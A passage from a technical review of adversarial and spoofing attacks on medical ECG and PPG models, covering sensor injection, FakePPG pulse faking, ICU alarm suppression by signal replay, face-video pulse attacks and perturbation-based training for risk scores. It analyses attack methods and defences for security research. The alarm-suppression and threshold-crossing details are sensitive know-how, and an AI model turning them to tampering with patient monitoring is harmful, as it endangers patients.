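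Ono and colleagues didn't test these causes one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. Better timing alone might raise the success rate a lot or hardly at all.

### Who could use such an attack

The team considered patients who want to hide an arrhythmia, hospital staff who want to bill for unnecessary treatment, and manufacturers who conspire with them. They thought insurers and pharmacies could also be accomplices, but without access to the device. Because the attack did so poorly even with full knowledge of the network, they concluded that it realistically requires a hospital insider who can handle the device and knows the classifier.

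In one of their scenarios, a physician fakes several S beats in a row to justify medication. They argue that a few successes are enough. But with a success rate of 12% and independent attempts, three consecutive successes would occur in only about 6% of two-minute trials, even if the attempts fell on consecutive heartbeats. Longer monitoring would give the attacker more chances, but it would also leave more visible bumps in the trace for somebody to find.

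### Hardware tests since 2021

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a test of an adversarial perturbation on physical ECG equipment. According to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, Ono's team published a journal version, *Adversarial Beats*, in January 2026. *Beyond Input Stability* lists injection into the sensor among the threats to ECG wearables but reports no hardware test.

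The closest later experiment was on brain signals. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes how researchers sent radio signals into the electrode wires of EEG equipment from about three metres away, even through walls, and took control of a virtual keyboard, a drone and a meditation program. A strong enough radio signal completely replaced the user's real brain signal, so this attack is more like the false pulse of 2013 than a small perturbation.

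Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, explain why the difference matters. They write the voltage at the sensor as

$$V(t) = V_{\text{true}}(t) + T\big(V_{\text{adv}}(t)\big),$$

where $V_{\text{adv}}$ is what the attacker transmits and $T$ describes how the path to the sensor changes it. $T$ depends on the distance, the angle and the device's casing, among other things. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a device hardly needs to know it. To deliver a particular waveform, the attacker has to anticipate $T$ and also control the timing and amplitude precisely. A patient who turns over in bed would change $T$. The wired experiment avoided this whole problem and still rarely produced the intended label, so a wireless version would probably do worse.

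### Four ways to reach the signal

An attacker who can reach the data after digitization avoids nearly all of these physical difficulties.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Can the attacker fit the perturbation to the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | Contact with the device, or a transmitter close to it | No, the heartbeat is still to come |
| Device firmware | A role in manufacturing, or a way to replace the device's software | Yes, if the device finishes recording before it analyses |
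| Data in transit | Control of the link to the phone or server | Yes, if the attacker can hold the data back briefly |
| Stored files | Permission to change files on the phone or server | Yes |

In *A systematic security analysis of medical internet of things (MIoT) ecosystems*, Akinbi and Raj (2025) tested three portable ECG devices sold to the public: the Beurer BM 95, the KardiaMobile 6L and the OMRON Complete. They found weaknesses in the Bluetooth connections and recovered patients' data in simulated attacks on the paired phones. Reading data is easier than changing it without detection, so these findings make the last two routes plausible but don't show that an attacker can alter an ECG.

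Anyone who can change the data could also replace the whole recording with somebody else's. This needs no knowledge of the network, and it fools a doctor as well as a machine. The drawback is that ECGs differ between people. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning*

A 2025 paper describes models that learn the lasting features of a person's ECG and use them to detect tampering. Their accuracy averaged more than 98% on data from 54 people doing seven physical activities. A small adversarial perturbation leaves the patient's own heartbeat almost intact, so it might pass a check that would detect a substituted recording.

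### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its June 2025 cybersecurity guidance with the current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The guidance covers secure design, labelling and the documents manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the update added no new technical requirements and mainly brought the text into line with new rules on quality management.

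The recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out. But the guidance also explains section 524B of the federal law on drugs and devices, which does impose duties on makers of "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet. Zakia Alavoodin, a regulatory affairs specialist, lists three:

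- a plan for managing cybersecurity after the device is on the market
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device

The list of components helps a manufacturer check whether its firmware contains a part with a known flaw. The duty to secure "related systems" is relevant to data in transit and stored files, since an ECG often passes through a phone and a server. The plan for devices already on sale matters for weaknesses like those in the Bluetooth connections, which outsiders may discover years later.

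Protecting the software and data is much less effective against a perturbation that enters at the sensor. A device's cryptographic signature on a recording proves that nobody has changed the file since the device created it, but a recording that was already perturbed when the device digitized it also gets a valid signature.

Foo Kune and colleagues proposed defences for the sensor. Shielding and filtering weakened the injected signals but didn't eliminate them, so the team added a monitor that measures interference around the device and warns when the reading may be contaminated. For pacemakers, they proposed sending a test pulse to the heart. Heart tissue can't respond again until it has recovered from the last beat, so a signal that shows an earlier response must be forged. The interference monitor would probably miss an attack like that of Ono and colleagues, because it delivers the perturbation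 through a wire, without a radio transmission.

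## False pulse signals: attacks on PPG devices and alarms

A PPG sensor measures light, so an attacker can give it a false signal without a wire or a radio transmitter. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered the sensor with a small electronic panel that made it record the pulse of a person who was not present.

A fabricated pulse replaces the recording altogether, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which should leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. If the fabricated pulse has the irregular rhythm of AF, a cardiologist would diagnose AF, and a model that does the same has read the signal correctly. Such an attack tests whether a device can recognize that a signal doesn't come from its wearer, but it provides little evidence of how the model handles small changes to a real pulse. Most published attacks on PPG use fabricated pulses.

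### An artificial pulse made with liquid crystal

Wang and colleagues' device, FakePPG, fakes a pulse by altering the sensor's own light. The light passes through a liquid crystal panel, whose transparency depends on the voltage across it, and reflects back to the detector. When the panel darkens and clears in the rhythm of a heartbeat, the sensor records a pulse. Faking a pulse by shining a lamp at the sensor is harder because about 82% of the sensors they surveyed cancel out ambient light.

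The attacker first needs a few seconds of the victim's real PPG. A video of the victim may be enough, since Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Video is All You Need*, fooled PPG login systems with pulse waves that they had recovered from video clips. A search program then adjusts the panel until the average pulse on a test sensor, $S$, resembles the victim's average pulse, $S_{\text{ref}}$. It minimizes

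$$\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert S - S_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in a pulse. To fake AF, the program also varies the spacing and height of the pulses as in a recording of a real AF patient. Neither step uses the classifier under attack. PGD looks for the change that most misleads a particular model, whereas FakePPG looks for the most lifelike signal.

### What the success rates count

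The team recorded fingertip PPG from 30 healthy volunteers with three commercial sensors and added wrist recordings of six people from a public dataset. During the attacks, the sensor lay unworn on a desk.

The AF detector under attack was a random forest that used 68 measures of heart rate variability. FakePPG tried to produce both AF and normal results, and its success rate across all trials reached 96.7%. On two of the three sensors, every attempt to fake AF succeeded. However, the rhythms that FakePPG copied came from the same public dataset used to train the detector. If the team didn't keep the patients separate, the detector may have classified rhythms from its own training data. The test also didn't include a neural network that detects AF from the raw waveform.

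The second headline figure, 91.2%, is the share of people whom FakePPG impersonated at least once in ten attempts, averaged over five recognition systems. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance, all ten would fail for only about one person in 10,000 ($0.4^{10}$). FakePPG failed on about 9% of people, which suggests that some are much harder to imitate than others. On the noisiest sensor, for example, the attack worked for 94.5% of men but 69.7% of women. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to weaker blood flow in women's fingertips, which made the pulse that the search had to copy less stable.

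The attacker also has to get very close. Single attempts succeeded more than half the time only within 1 to 5 cm, depending on the sensor. When the attacker held the panel by hand, the success rate per attempt fell from 92.8% to 60.4%. The short range is no obstacle for owners who want to falsify their own records, such as a suspect who needs heart rate data to support an alibi.

### Commercial devices and countermeasures

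Wang and colleagues then tested FakePPG on smartwatches from Apple and Huawei, a Samsung phone, a medical pulse oximeter and two health apps. It brought the heart rate reading within 5% of the target in 90% of attempts, and it succeeded in 80% of attempts to falsify heart rate variability and AF results. Most of the variability and AF failures happened because the watches detected that they weren't on a wrist. The Huawei watch stored both false AF warnings and false normal results.

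These rates are far higher than the 3 to 5 in 40 for injection into an ECG sensor. A likely reason is that FakePPG doesn't have to line up its signal with a real heartbeat. It can't fake blood oxygen, though, because that would require controlling red and infrared light separately.

The panel changes its transparency about 100 times a second, which leaves tiny steps in the signal that skin would not produce. A classifier trained to find these steps was 99.3% accurate on raw signals sampled at 500 Hz, but only 81.9% accurate after the usual noise filter smoothed them. Since most wearables sample below 100 Hz, manufacturers would have to raise the sampling rate at least fivefold and run the check before filtering. A more expensive panel might leave no visible steps.

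The team also proposed comparing the pulse with readings from motion or temperature sensors to confirm that a living person is wearing the device, but did not test this. The check would probably not stop an attack that changes the wearer's actual pulse. In *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff* (2023), Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues made pulse peaks disappear from a PPG by squeezing the upper arm, in an experiment with seven people. In such an attack, the sensor correctly measures blood flow that the attacker has altered.

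### False signals and intensive-care alarms

In intensive care, a false signal can suppress an alarm that a patient needs. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) built a set of test signals to measure how often this happens. They started with 627 recordings from a 2015 PhysioNet competition, each containing both ECG and PPG. Each recording covers the period around an alarm that experts had judged true (231 cases) or false (396).

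From these they chose 1,173 clean ten-second windows and altered each one in 33 to 38 ways for every type of attacker, always keeping the original. They could then run the same alarm rule on both versions and see whether the attack had created an alarm or suppressed one. The attacks fall into three groups:

- Replay: an earlier segment, from the same patient or another, replaces about two seconds of the signal.
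- Crafted changes: the attacker adds a spike, a slow drift or a constant offset, or freezes the signal at one value. Each comes in four strengths, and the result lies either inside or outside the plausible range for that signal.
- Rate warp: the attacker stretches or squeezes four seconds of both signals by 5% to 35%, so the heart seems slower or faster.

The attacker controls the PPG, the ECG or both. An attacker who controls both can change them independently or coordinate the changes so that the two signals still match. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins defined all the attacks in advance, without using any model's gradients. Many of the changes are large. For example, the smallest spike is half a standard deviation of the signal.

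Six general-purpose detectors were trained only on normal PPG windows, with thresholds set to flag 10% of normal windows in a separate validation set. They detected 89% to 98% of the longer-lasting changes outside the plausible range and 38% to 68% of those inside it. None detected more than about 20% of the replayed segments, which are genuine pulses and so show little sign of tampering in their shape.

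### What a second signal adds

An ECG should help expose a false PPG, because a pulse should follow each R peak a fraction of a second later. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins built a detector on this principle, but its AUC for PPG replays was only 0.61. Heartbeat timing varies so much in intensive-care patients that a two-second replay is hard to detect.

Changing both signals independently made an attack easier to detect than changing the PPG alone. When Ugwuabonyi and Perkins compared each altered window with its own original, the six detectors' AUCs rose from 0.72–0.83 to 0.78–0.89. But when the attacker replayed the same moment in both signals or warped both together, the AUCs were 0.49–0.55, about chance.

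Adding PPG to an ECG monitor can also change when its alarm sounds. The experiment simulated two monitors, one that used only the ECG and one that sounded an alarm only if ECG and PPG agreed. It used simple rules for three emergencies: no heartbeat for four seconds, a heart rate below 40 beats per minute for five beats, and a rate above 140 for 17 beats. Requiring agreement cut the share of false "no heartbeat" alarms that the monitor repeated from 52% to 4.5%, but it also cut the share of true ones that the monitor caught from 88% to 65%, even without an attack.

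The table gives the share of attacked windows in which the alarm decision changed.

| Attack | ECG-only monitor: created | ECG-only monitor: suppressed | Agreement monitor: created | Agreement monitor: suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG replay | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 38% |
| PPG outside plausible range | 0% | 0% | 5.5% | 45% |
| ECG replay | 6.0% | 36% | 0.2% | 26% |
| ECG outside plausible range | 41% | 23% | 2.2% | 40% |
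| Coordinated replay of both | 5.7% | 32% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Coordinated rate warp | 7.5% | 19% | 3.1% | 24% |

Requiring the ECG and PPG to agree makes it hard to cause a false alarm through one signal, but it lets anyone who controls the PPG suppress a true alarm. Suppose a patient's heart pauses for six seconds. If the attacker replays two seconds of earlier pulses in the middle of the pause, the PPG shows two gaps of about two seconds, neither long enough for an alarm. The ECG still shows the full pause, but the monitor doesn't sound an alarm because the PPG doesn't show it too. The suppression rates for this monitor are rough because it had sounded a true alarm in only 47 of the original windows.

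A hospital can't rely on a classifier to filter out the attacks, either. A random forest trained to sort windows into attacks, sensor faults and real emergencies had an F1 score of 0.97 for attacks, but it recognized only 2 of 92 emergency windows and labelled 71 as attacks. A monitor that discarded every window labelled as an attack would therefore ignore most of the emergency windows. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins suggest using evidence beyond the waveform, such as cryptographic proof of which device sent the data. As with ECGs, that would not stop a false signal introduced at the sensor.

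Detection is probably harder still on wearables. In *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a false-data detector performed worse on data from wrist and chest sensors than on intensive-care recordings. The wearers were healthy people whose signals changed with stress and amusement, and small attacks were hard to distinguish from these normal changes.

### Changing the heart rate in a face video

The published experiment closest to a small, computed perturbation of a pulse signal uses video. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so software can estimate the pulse from a recording of the face. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021), Speth, Vance and colleagues attacked RPNet, a convolutional network that turns a video into a pulse wave with one value per frame. The strongest frequency in that wave gives the heart rate.

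There is no wrong class to aim for here, so the attacker chooses a wave that the network should output, such as a sine wave at 180 beats per minute. Call this target $\tilde y$, and let $J$ be a loss that measures how far the network's output is from it. The attack repeats two steps:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,\tilde y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,\tilde y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

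This attack resembles PGD, except that $g$ accumulates the gradients from earlier steps. With $\mu = 0.9$, the attack keeps 90% of the previous total at each step, which helps it get past solutions that are only locally good. The minus sign moves the output towards the target. Speth and colleagues took 50 steps of size 1/50, so no colour value could change by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

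They tested videos of 11 people with 12 target rates, from 20 to 240 beats per minute.

| What the attacker can do | Average distance from the target rate | Share of time closer to the target than to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel separately | 0.0 | 99.9% |
| Change each frame uniformly | 0.0 | 99.9% |
| Only brighten each frame uniformly | 0.0 | 99.9% |
| Only brighten each frame uniformly, without knowing the real pulse | 5.1 | 92.9% |

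The last column measures success leniently. If the true rate is 80 and the target is 180, an estimate of 131 counts as a success. The distances in the middle column are more convincing because they show that the estimate nearly always matched the target rate.

The attack probably works so well because the real pulse is too faint to see in the video. A perturbation can therefore be as strong as the pulse signal and still be invisible. The 10 µV changes to ECGs, by contrast, were tiny compared with the heartbeat signal. Speth and colleagues do not report testing whether the perturbation survives ordinary video compression.

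### From a perturbation to a false pulse

In the physical version of the attack, the team put a coloured LED just below the chin of four volunteers, outside the camera's view. It flickered in colours derived from the digital attack, at 40, 120, 200 or 300 beats per minute, the last of which is beyond the normal range of a human heart. RPNet's average error rose from 0.06 to 26.9 beats per minute, but only 29.8% of the time was its estimate closer to the target rate than to the true one. The attack failed when the LED was too far from the face.

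The same light had very different effects on POS and CHROM, two older methods that use fixed colour formulas instead of a trained network. The estimate was closer to the target 93.0% of the time for POS and 5.9% of the time for CHROM. CHROM filters out rates below 42 and above 240 beats per minute, which excludes two of the four targets. Without this filter, its average error under attack rose from 2.7 to 86.3 beats per minute.

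The LED misled POS, which has no trained weights, more reliably than it misled RPNet. The light therefore probably worked mainly as a false pulse, without exploiting anything peculiar to RPNet. A test on a 3D-printed face mask supports this. The mask has no pulse, but under the flickering light RPNet's estimate stayed within 2 beats per minute of the target the whole time.

Speth and colleagues suggest adversarial training, combining several colour formulas, or measuring the pulse in infrared, but they tested none of these as a defence. The LED attack would not carry over directly to a watch, because its sensor sits against the skin and often cancels ambient light.

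### What an attack on blood pressure would try to do

Some PPG models output a blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Such a regression model has no boundary between classes for the attacker to cross. Write $f(x)$ for the model's estimate from a recording $x$. An attacker who wants the largest possible error solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \lvert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rvert,$$

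and one who wants a particular reading $y^*$ solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big(f(x+\delta) - y^*\big)^2.$$

A study of an attack on PPG-based blood pressure estimates should report how far the estimate moved and in which direction, since lowering it can hide high blood pressure and raising it can lead to unnecessary treatment. A success rate is meaningful only once someone has defined which shifts count as harmful.

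The linear explanation of small perturbations also applies here. As a hypothetical example, suppose a recording has 1,000 samples and the blood pressure estimate changes by an average of 0.2 mmHg when one sample changes by one standard deviation. An attacker who can change every sample by up to 0.05 standard deviations could then shift the estimate by up to $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ mmHg.

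In *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026), one model's estimates were off by an average of 4.75 mmHg for systolic pressure (the higher number) and 2.90 mmHg for diastolic when it also received the patient's age, sex and body mass index. A 10 mmHg shift from an attack would be about twice the usual systolic error. Even a 3 mmHg shift could matter if it always went in the same direction, because averaging many readings reduces random errors but not a constant shift.

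Wu and colleagues found no attack on blood pressure alone when they reviewed the field in 2021. They suggested that blood pressure may not be an interesting target because it consists of only two numbers, measured occasionally. This reasoning doesn't apply to PPG models, which take a whole waveform as input. The review also describes a successful attack on regression models that use EEG, in which Meng and colleagues shifted estimates of drivers' fatigue and reaction time by a chosen amount. The perturbations also worked on models other than those used to compute them.

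Gradient attacks wouldn't work directly on every blood pressure model. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) lists many models that first extract features of the pulse and then apply a random forest or another classical method. An attacker would need a surrogate model or repeated queries to attack a random forest.

### Adversarial training that does not test security

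*PITN* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used adversarial perturbations to make blood pressure estimates more accurate. The study trained a separate model for each person and had few labelled heartbeats to work with, so it perturbed the training signals to shift the estimate as far as possible. It kept the original blood pressure as the correct answer and trained on both the original and perturbed signals.

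On one dataset, recorded with electrical sensors on the wrist, adding the perturbed signals to the training data reduced the typical systolic error from 11.4 to 11.1 mmHg. For PPG recordings from 30 people, the full method reduced it from 4.2 to 3.5 mmHg, but that method also includes a second training technique. All these errors were measured on unperturbed recordings, so the published results don't show how far an attacker could move the estimates or whether the training made this harder.

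The method's details give further reason for doubt. As printed, the procedure takes only two steps, and both follow the gradient at the unperturbed signal in the direction that raises the estimate. The model is therefore never trained on perturbations computed to lower the estimate, the kind that would hide high blood pressure.

The network also uses separate layers to normalize (rescale) its internal values for clean and perturbed signals. After training, it uses only the layers for clean signals. An attacked recording would pass through layers that were never trained on attacks, so some of the resistance learned in training may be lost.

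None of this counts against PITN as a way to improve accuracy with little data. To test its security, Rui Wang and colleagues would have to compute new perturbations against the trained model, using recordings it had not seen. They would then have to report the error in mmHg at several limits on perturbation size, both for attacks that raise the estimate and for attacks that lower it.

### The shortage of small-perturbation tests on PPG

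Searches of the preprint and medical literature in December 2026 found no gradient attack on a classifier or risk model that uses PPG from a skin sensor, though such a study may exist under another name. This gap is consistent with *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, which notes that few cardiovascular studies test their models against adversarial attacks.

Researchers have tested PPG models with ordinary disturbances. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues ran two AF detectors on 260,000 signals with artefacts of controlled types and lengths (*Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, 2026). The same artefact affected the two detectors differently. *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis* (2026) added random noise to PPG before classifying AF. These tests help show how a watch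 will perform in daily life, but a model that tolerates random noise may still fail under a perturbation of the same size computed to mislead it.

The two detectors that Sološenko and colleagues compared would make a good first target. One uses 25 seconds of raw PPG, and the other uses only measures of how irregular the rhythm is. On clean signals, the rhythm-based detector was better, with 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity, compared with 92% and 86% for the raw-PPG detector.

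The detector that uses the intervals between pulses may also be harder to attack. If the top of a pulse is a parabola, $A(1 - t^2/w^2)$, and the attacker adds a slight slope $s$, the peak moves by $s w^2/(2A)$. With a width $w$ of 150 ms and a slope of 1% of the pulse's height per 50 ms, it moves by only about 2 ms, far too little to make a regular rhythm look like AF. An attacker would probably have to make the software miss beats or detect extra ones. The raw-signal detector may rely on features of the pulse shape that a small perturbation can change more easily, but confirming this would require a test with computed perturbations.

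## Attacks on risk scores: a model for weak heart function in children

A cardiologist can see from the trace when a rhythm classifier has mislabeled AF as normal. A risk model predicts something the trace doesn't visibly show, such as how well the heart pumps or whether the patient will die within a year. If a perturbation changes the prediction, checking the ECG probably won't reveal the error. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) used adversarial perturbations to train a model that predicts weak heart function in children. They measured its accuracy only on unperturbed recordings, so the study doesn't show how far an attacker could move the scores.

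### Predictions that a cardiologist can't check

Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*, studied 13,417 patients over 50 treated on the wards or in the emergency department of an Israeli hospital. Their best model estimates the risk of death within a year from a patient's latest ECG, two earlier ones, the time between them, age and sex. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for a model that used 12 clinical variables, such as age, diabetes and heart failure, but no ECG. At a decision threshold of 24%, the ECG model flagged 70% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived.

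If an attacker can alter only the newest ECG, they control just part of this model's input. That might limit an attack, but Tsaban and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

Sudden cardiac death is harder to predict. Hernesniemi, Pukkila and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the 12-lead ECG in predicting short- and long-term risk*, followed 17,625 Finnish patients who had undergone X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries. Over a median of 7.5 years, 832 of them died suddenly or had an equivalent event, such as a cardiac arrest from which they were resuscitated. Their model had an AUC of only 0.68 with a single ECG. It consists of decision trees that use wave heights and durations measured by commercial software, so a gradient attack wouldn't work on it directly.

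Having a physician reread the ECG gives little protection against a wrong risk score. The review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* reports that Raghunath and colleagues predicted one-year mortality even from ECGs that physicians had read as completely normal. A second normal reading of such an ECG therefore doesn't show whether the score is right.

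PPG models make similar predictions. *SignalMC-MED* (Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested public encoders on ten-minute recordings from 22,256 emergency department visits. With the best encoder, estimates of kidney function correlated with the blood test at 0.57 from PPG, 0.59 from ECG and 0.61 from both. The method averages the encoder's output over sixty ten-second segments and then applies a linear model. Altering one segment therefore moves the final score only a sixtieth as far as altering all sixty in the same way, so an attacker would have to perturb most of the recording.

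### Is the correct answer still the same?

Han and colleagues asked two clinicians whether each perturbed ECG still belonged to its original class. No clinician can say whether a perturbed ECG still indicates the same risk, so researchers who attack risk scores need another way to check that a perturbation preserves the label.

An attack should be judged by whether the perturbed ECG still carries the same evidence about the heart. Requiring only that the label still be correct for the patient is far too easy to meet. The label for pumping function comes from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, so it stays correct however the stored ECG is edited. It would stay correct even if the whole trace were replaced with another child's, and no model could reasonably be expected to give the right answer from that trace.

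Researchers could use the ordinary variation between recordings to test indirectly whether a change in the score reflects a fault in the model. They could record two ECGs from one patient a few minutes apart, when the heart's pumping function can hardly have changed. If a perturbation is smaller than the difference between the two recordings but changes the score much more than that difference does, the evidence has probably stayed the same and the model is at fault. Clinicians can also confirm that the perturbation leaves visible findings, such as the rhythm and the width of the QRS complex, unchanged.

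Comparing scores with a second model, trained separately on other patients, would help only in some cases. If the second model's score barely changes, the perturbation probably exploits a peculiarity of the first model. If both scores change, we can't tell from the comparison whether the evidence has changed or the attack has transferred.

### A model for hospitals with few recordings

Yang and colleagues wanted to predict the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pumps out with each beat. The median in their data was 62%. Their main outcome was an LVEF of 40% or less, which indicates at least moderately weak heart function. Early detection allows treatment to begin before heart failure develops.

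The ECGs came from a large US children's hospital. Each had twelve leads and lasted about eight seconds.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 124,265 | 54,230 |
| Patients | 49,158 | 21,068 |
| ECGs with LVEF of 40% or less | 3,381 (2.7%) | 1,473 (2.7%) |
| ECGs from patients with pacemakers | 2,732 (2.2%) | 1,145 (2.1%) |

The study is about congenital heart disease, but only 24.1% of the patients in the test set had it. Yang and colleagues included other patients, such as those with heart muscle disease, to give the model more examples of weak hearts.

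Few hospitals have this much data. To simulate a smaller hospital, the team also trained models on a random tenth of the training set, or roughly 12,400 ECGs. About 340 of these would have come from patients with an LVEF of 40% or less.

### Perturbations that should still look like ECGs

The method adds computed variants of the most uncertain recordings to the training data. It works as follows.

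1. Run the current network on the training ECGs and compute the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of outcome $c$. With two outcomes, entropy is highest at a probability of 50%. Keep the 30% of recordings with the highest entropy.
2. Convert each of these ECGs to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, and pass it through an encoder that compresses it into a list of numbers.
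3. Use 20 steps of PGD to change those numbers so that the network's loss rises. A decoder turns the result back into an ECG.
4. Smooth the perturbation with the five kernels that Han and colleagues used for SAP.
5. Train the network on the original and the perturbed recordings, with the original LVEF as the correct answer for both. Then select the most uncertain recordings again.

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from the compressed version. Because this one learned from real paediatric ECGs, its output should resemble an ECG even after the attack has changed the compressed numbers. Yang and colleagues call such perturbations "on-manifold", meaning they stay within the range of realistic signals. The researchers didn't ask cardiologists whether the altered ECGs looked real.

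For a network $f$, a recording $x$ and its label $y$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\;\; \ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big) - 0.1\,\cos(x',\,x), \qquad x' = \operatorname{Dec}\big(\operatorname{Enc}(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The cosine term is supposed to keep the perturbed ECG similar to the original. As printed, though, it has the wrong sign. The cosine is highest when the two signals match, so subtracting it rewards the attack for making them differ. The effect is probably small. If the cosine fell from 1 to 0.95, the total would rise by only 0.005.

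The stated limit on $\delta$ also seems to have no effect. The limit is 0.5, but if the attack starts from zero, as the description suggests, twenty steps of 0.001 can change each compressed number by at most 0.02. The compressed numbers have no equivalent in microvolts, so the perturbations can't be compared with the 10 µV attacks on rhythm classifiers.

The method judges how "borderline" a recording is by how close its score is to 50%, not by how close it is to a clinical decision threshold. Only 2.7% of the ECGs show the main outcome. If the scores also average 2.7%, at most 5.4% of recordings can score 50% or more, so most of the selected 30% must score below 50%. A clinic might well set its threshold at 5%, but the method treats a child with that score as less uncertain than one with a score of 20%.

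### Better accuracy with a tenth of the data

On the whole test set, an ordinary network trained on all the data detected an LVEF of 40% or less with an AUC of 0.94. Training on a tenth of the data reduced the AUC to 0.88. When the perturbed recordings were added to that tenth, the AUC was within 0.03 of that of the network trained on all the data, for every LVEF cut-off.

The gain was larger for patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs are hard to interpret because the device triggers the beats. The table gives AUCs for this group after training on a tenth of the data. The last two rows each show the result with one part of the method removed.

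| Training method | LVEF ≤ 50% | LVEF ≤ 40% | LVEF ≤ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Full method | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Perturbing all recordings, not just uncertain ones | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Perturbing the ECG directly, without the autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Both parts seem to help, but even the version that perturbs the ECG directly clearly outperformed ordinary training. An AUC of 0.73 is still modest.

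All these figures describe unperturbed recordings, because Yang and colleagues never attacked the finished networks. They use "robustness" mainly to mean that a model works well with little training data. The study therefore uses attacks as data augmentation, to get more training examples from the same recordings, much as PITN did for blood pressure. The team's own explanation fits this reading. One measure of the gap between the training and test data in the network's internal representation fell from 0.395 to 0.329 once the training data included perturbed recordings.

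It is less clear that the perturbations have to be adversarial. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on ECGs with random noise in four frequency bands, which is the natural comparison, but they show its results only in a chart. The figures in their text compare adversarial training only with ordinary training. Another useful control would be to train on ECGs passed through the autoencoder without perturbation. No autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, so some of the benefit may come from training on slightly altered copies.

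The training may also have made the network harder to attack. As with PITN, testing this would require computing new perturbations against the finished network, both through the autoencoder and directly on the ECG. The direct attack matters because attackers aren't limited to signals that the autoencoder can produce.

### A small shift across a threshold

A security test of a risk score also has to decide what counts as success. Suppose that a clinic sends every child with a score above 5% for an echocardiogram, and that an attacker wants to lower a score from 6% to 4%. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the change needed is

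$$\ln\frac{0.06}{0.94} - \ln\frac{0.04}{0.96} = -2.75 + 3.18 = 0.43.$$

In the background section's invented example, a 10 µV perturbation moved the logit by 4.5. The shift from 6% to 4% requires about a tenth of that logit change, so if the risk model responds equally strongly, slightly less than 1 µV at each sample would be enough. An even smaller perturbation would move the score below the threshold.

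| Original score | Logit change needed to reach 5% | Perturbation at 0.45 logits per µV |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.10 | 0.2 µV |
| 6% | 0.19 | 0.4 µV |
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.7 µV |
| 20% | 1.56 | 3.5 µV |
| 50% | 2.94 | 6.5 µV |
| 80% | 4.33 | 9.6 µV |

The logit changes are exact, but the microvolt figures depend on the invented gradient. PTB-XL stores voltages in 1 µV steps, so rounding would erase the two smallest perturbations if they were saved in its files.

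Scores just above the threshold are the easiest to push below it, and changing one of them does the least harm. If the scores are accurate, only 6 of every 100 children with a score of 6% have a weak heart, and the decision to scan them was already a close call. Pushing a score of 50% below the threshold is much worse for the child, but it takes about 15 times as large a change in the logit.

With some scores, a small change in the model's output can make a patient's risk appear very different. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) describes a score of 0, 1 or 2 that combines two yes-or-no predictions from the ECG, one for a raised marker of inflammation and one for low albumin, a blood protein. Among 115,921 patients, mortality within a year was 5.2% for a score of 0, 14.4% for 1 and 22.0% for 2. A perturbation that pushes one prediction just across its cut-off can move a patient from the 14.4% group to the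 5.2% group, even though the network's output has barely changed.

### Why AUC isn't enough

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An attack that lowers every patient's logit by 0.43 therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, but at a threshold of 5% the model no longer flags patients whose original scores were between 5% and about 7.5%. Conversely, an attack that reshuffles scores between 0.1% and 1% can lower the AUC without changing any decision at that threshold.

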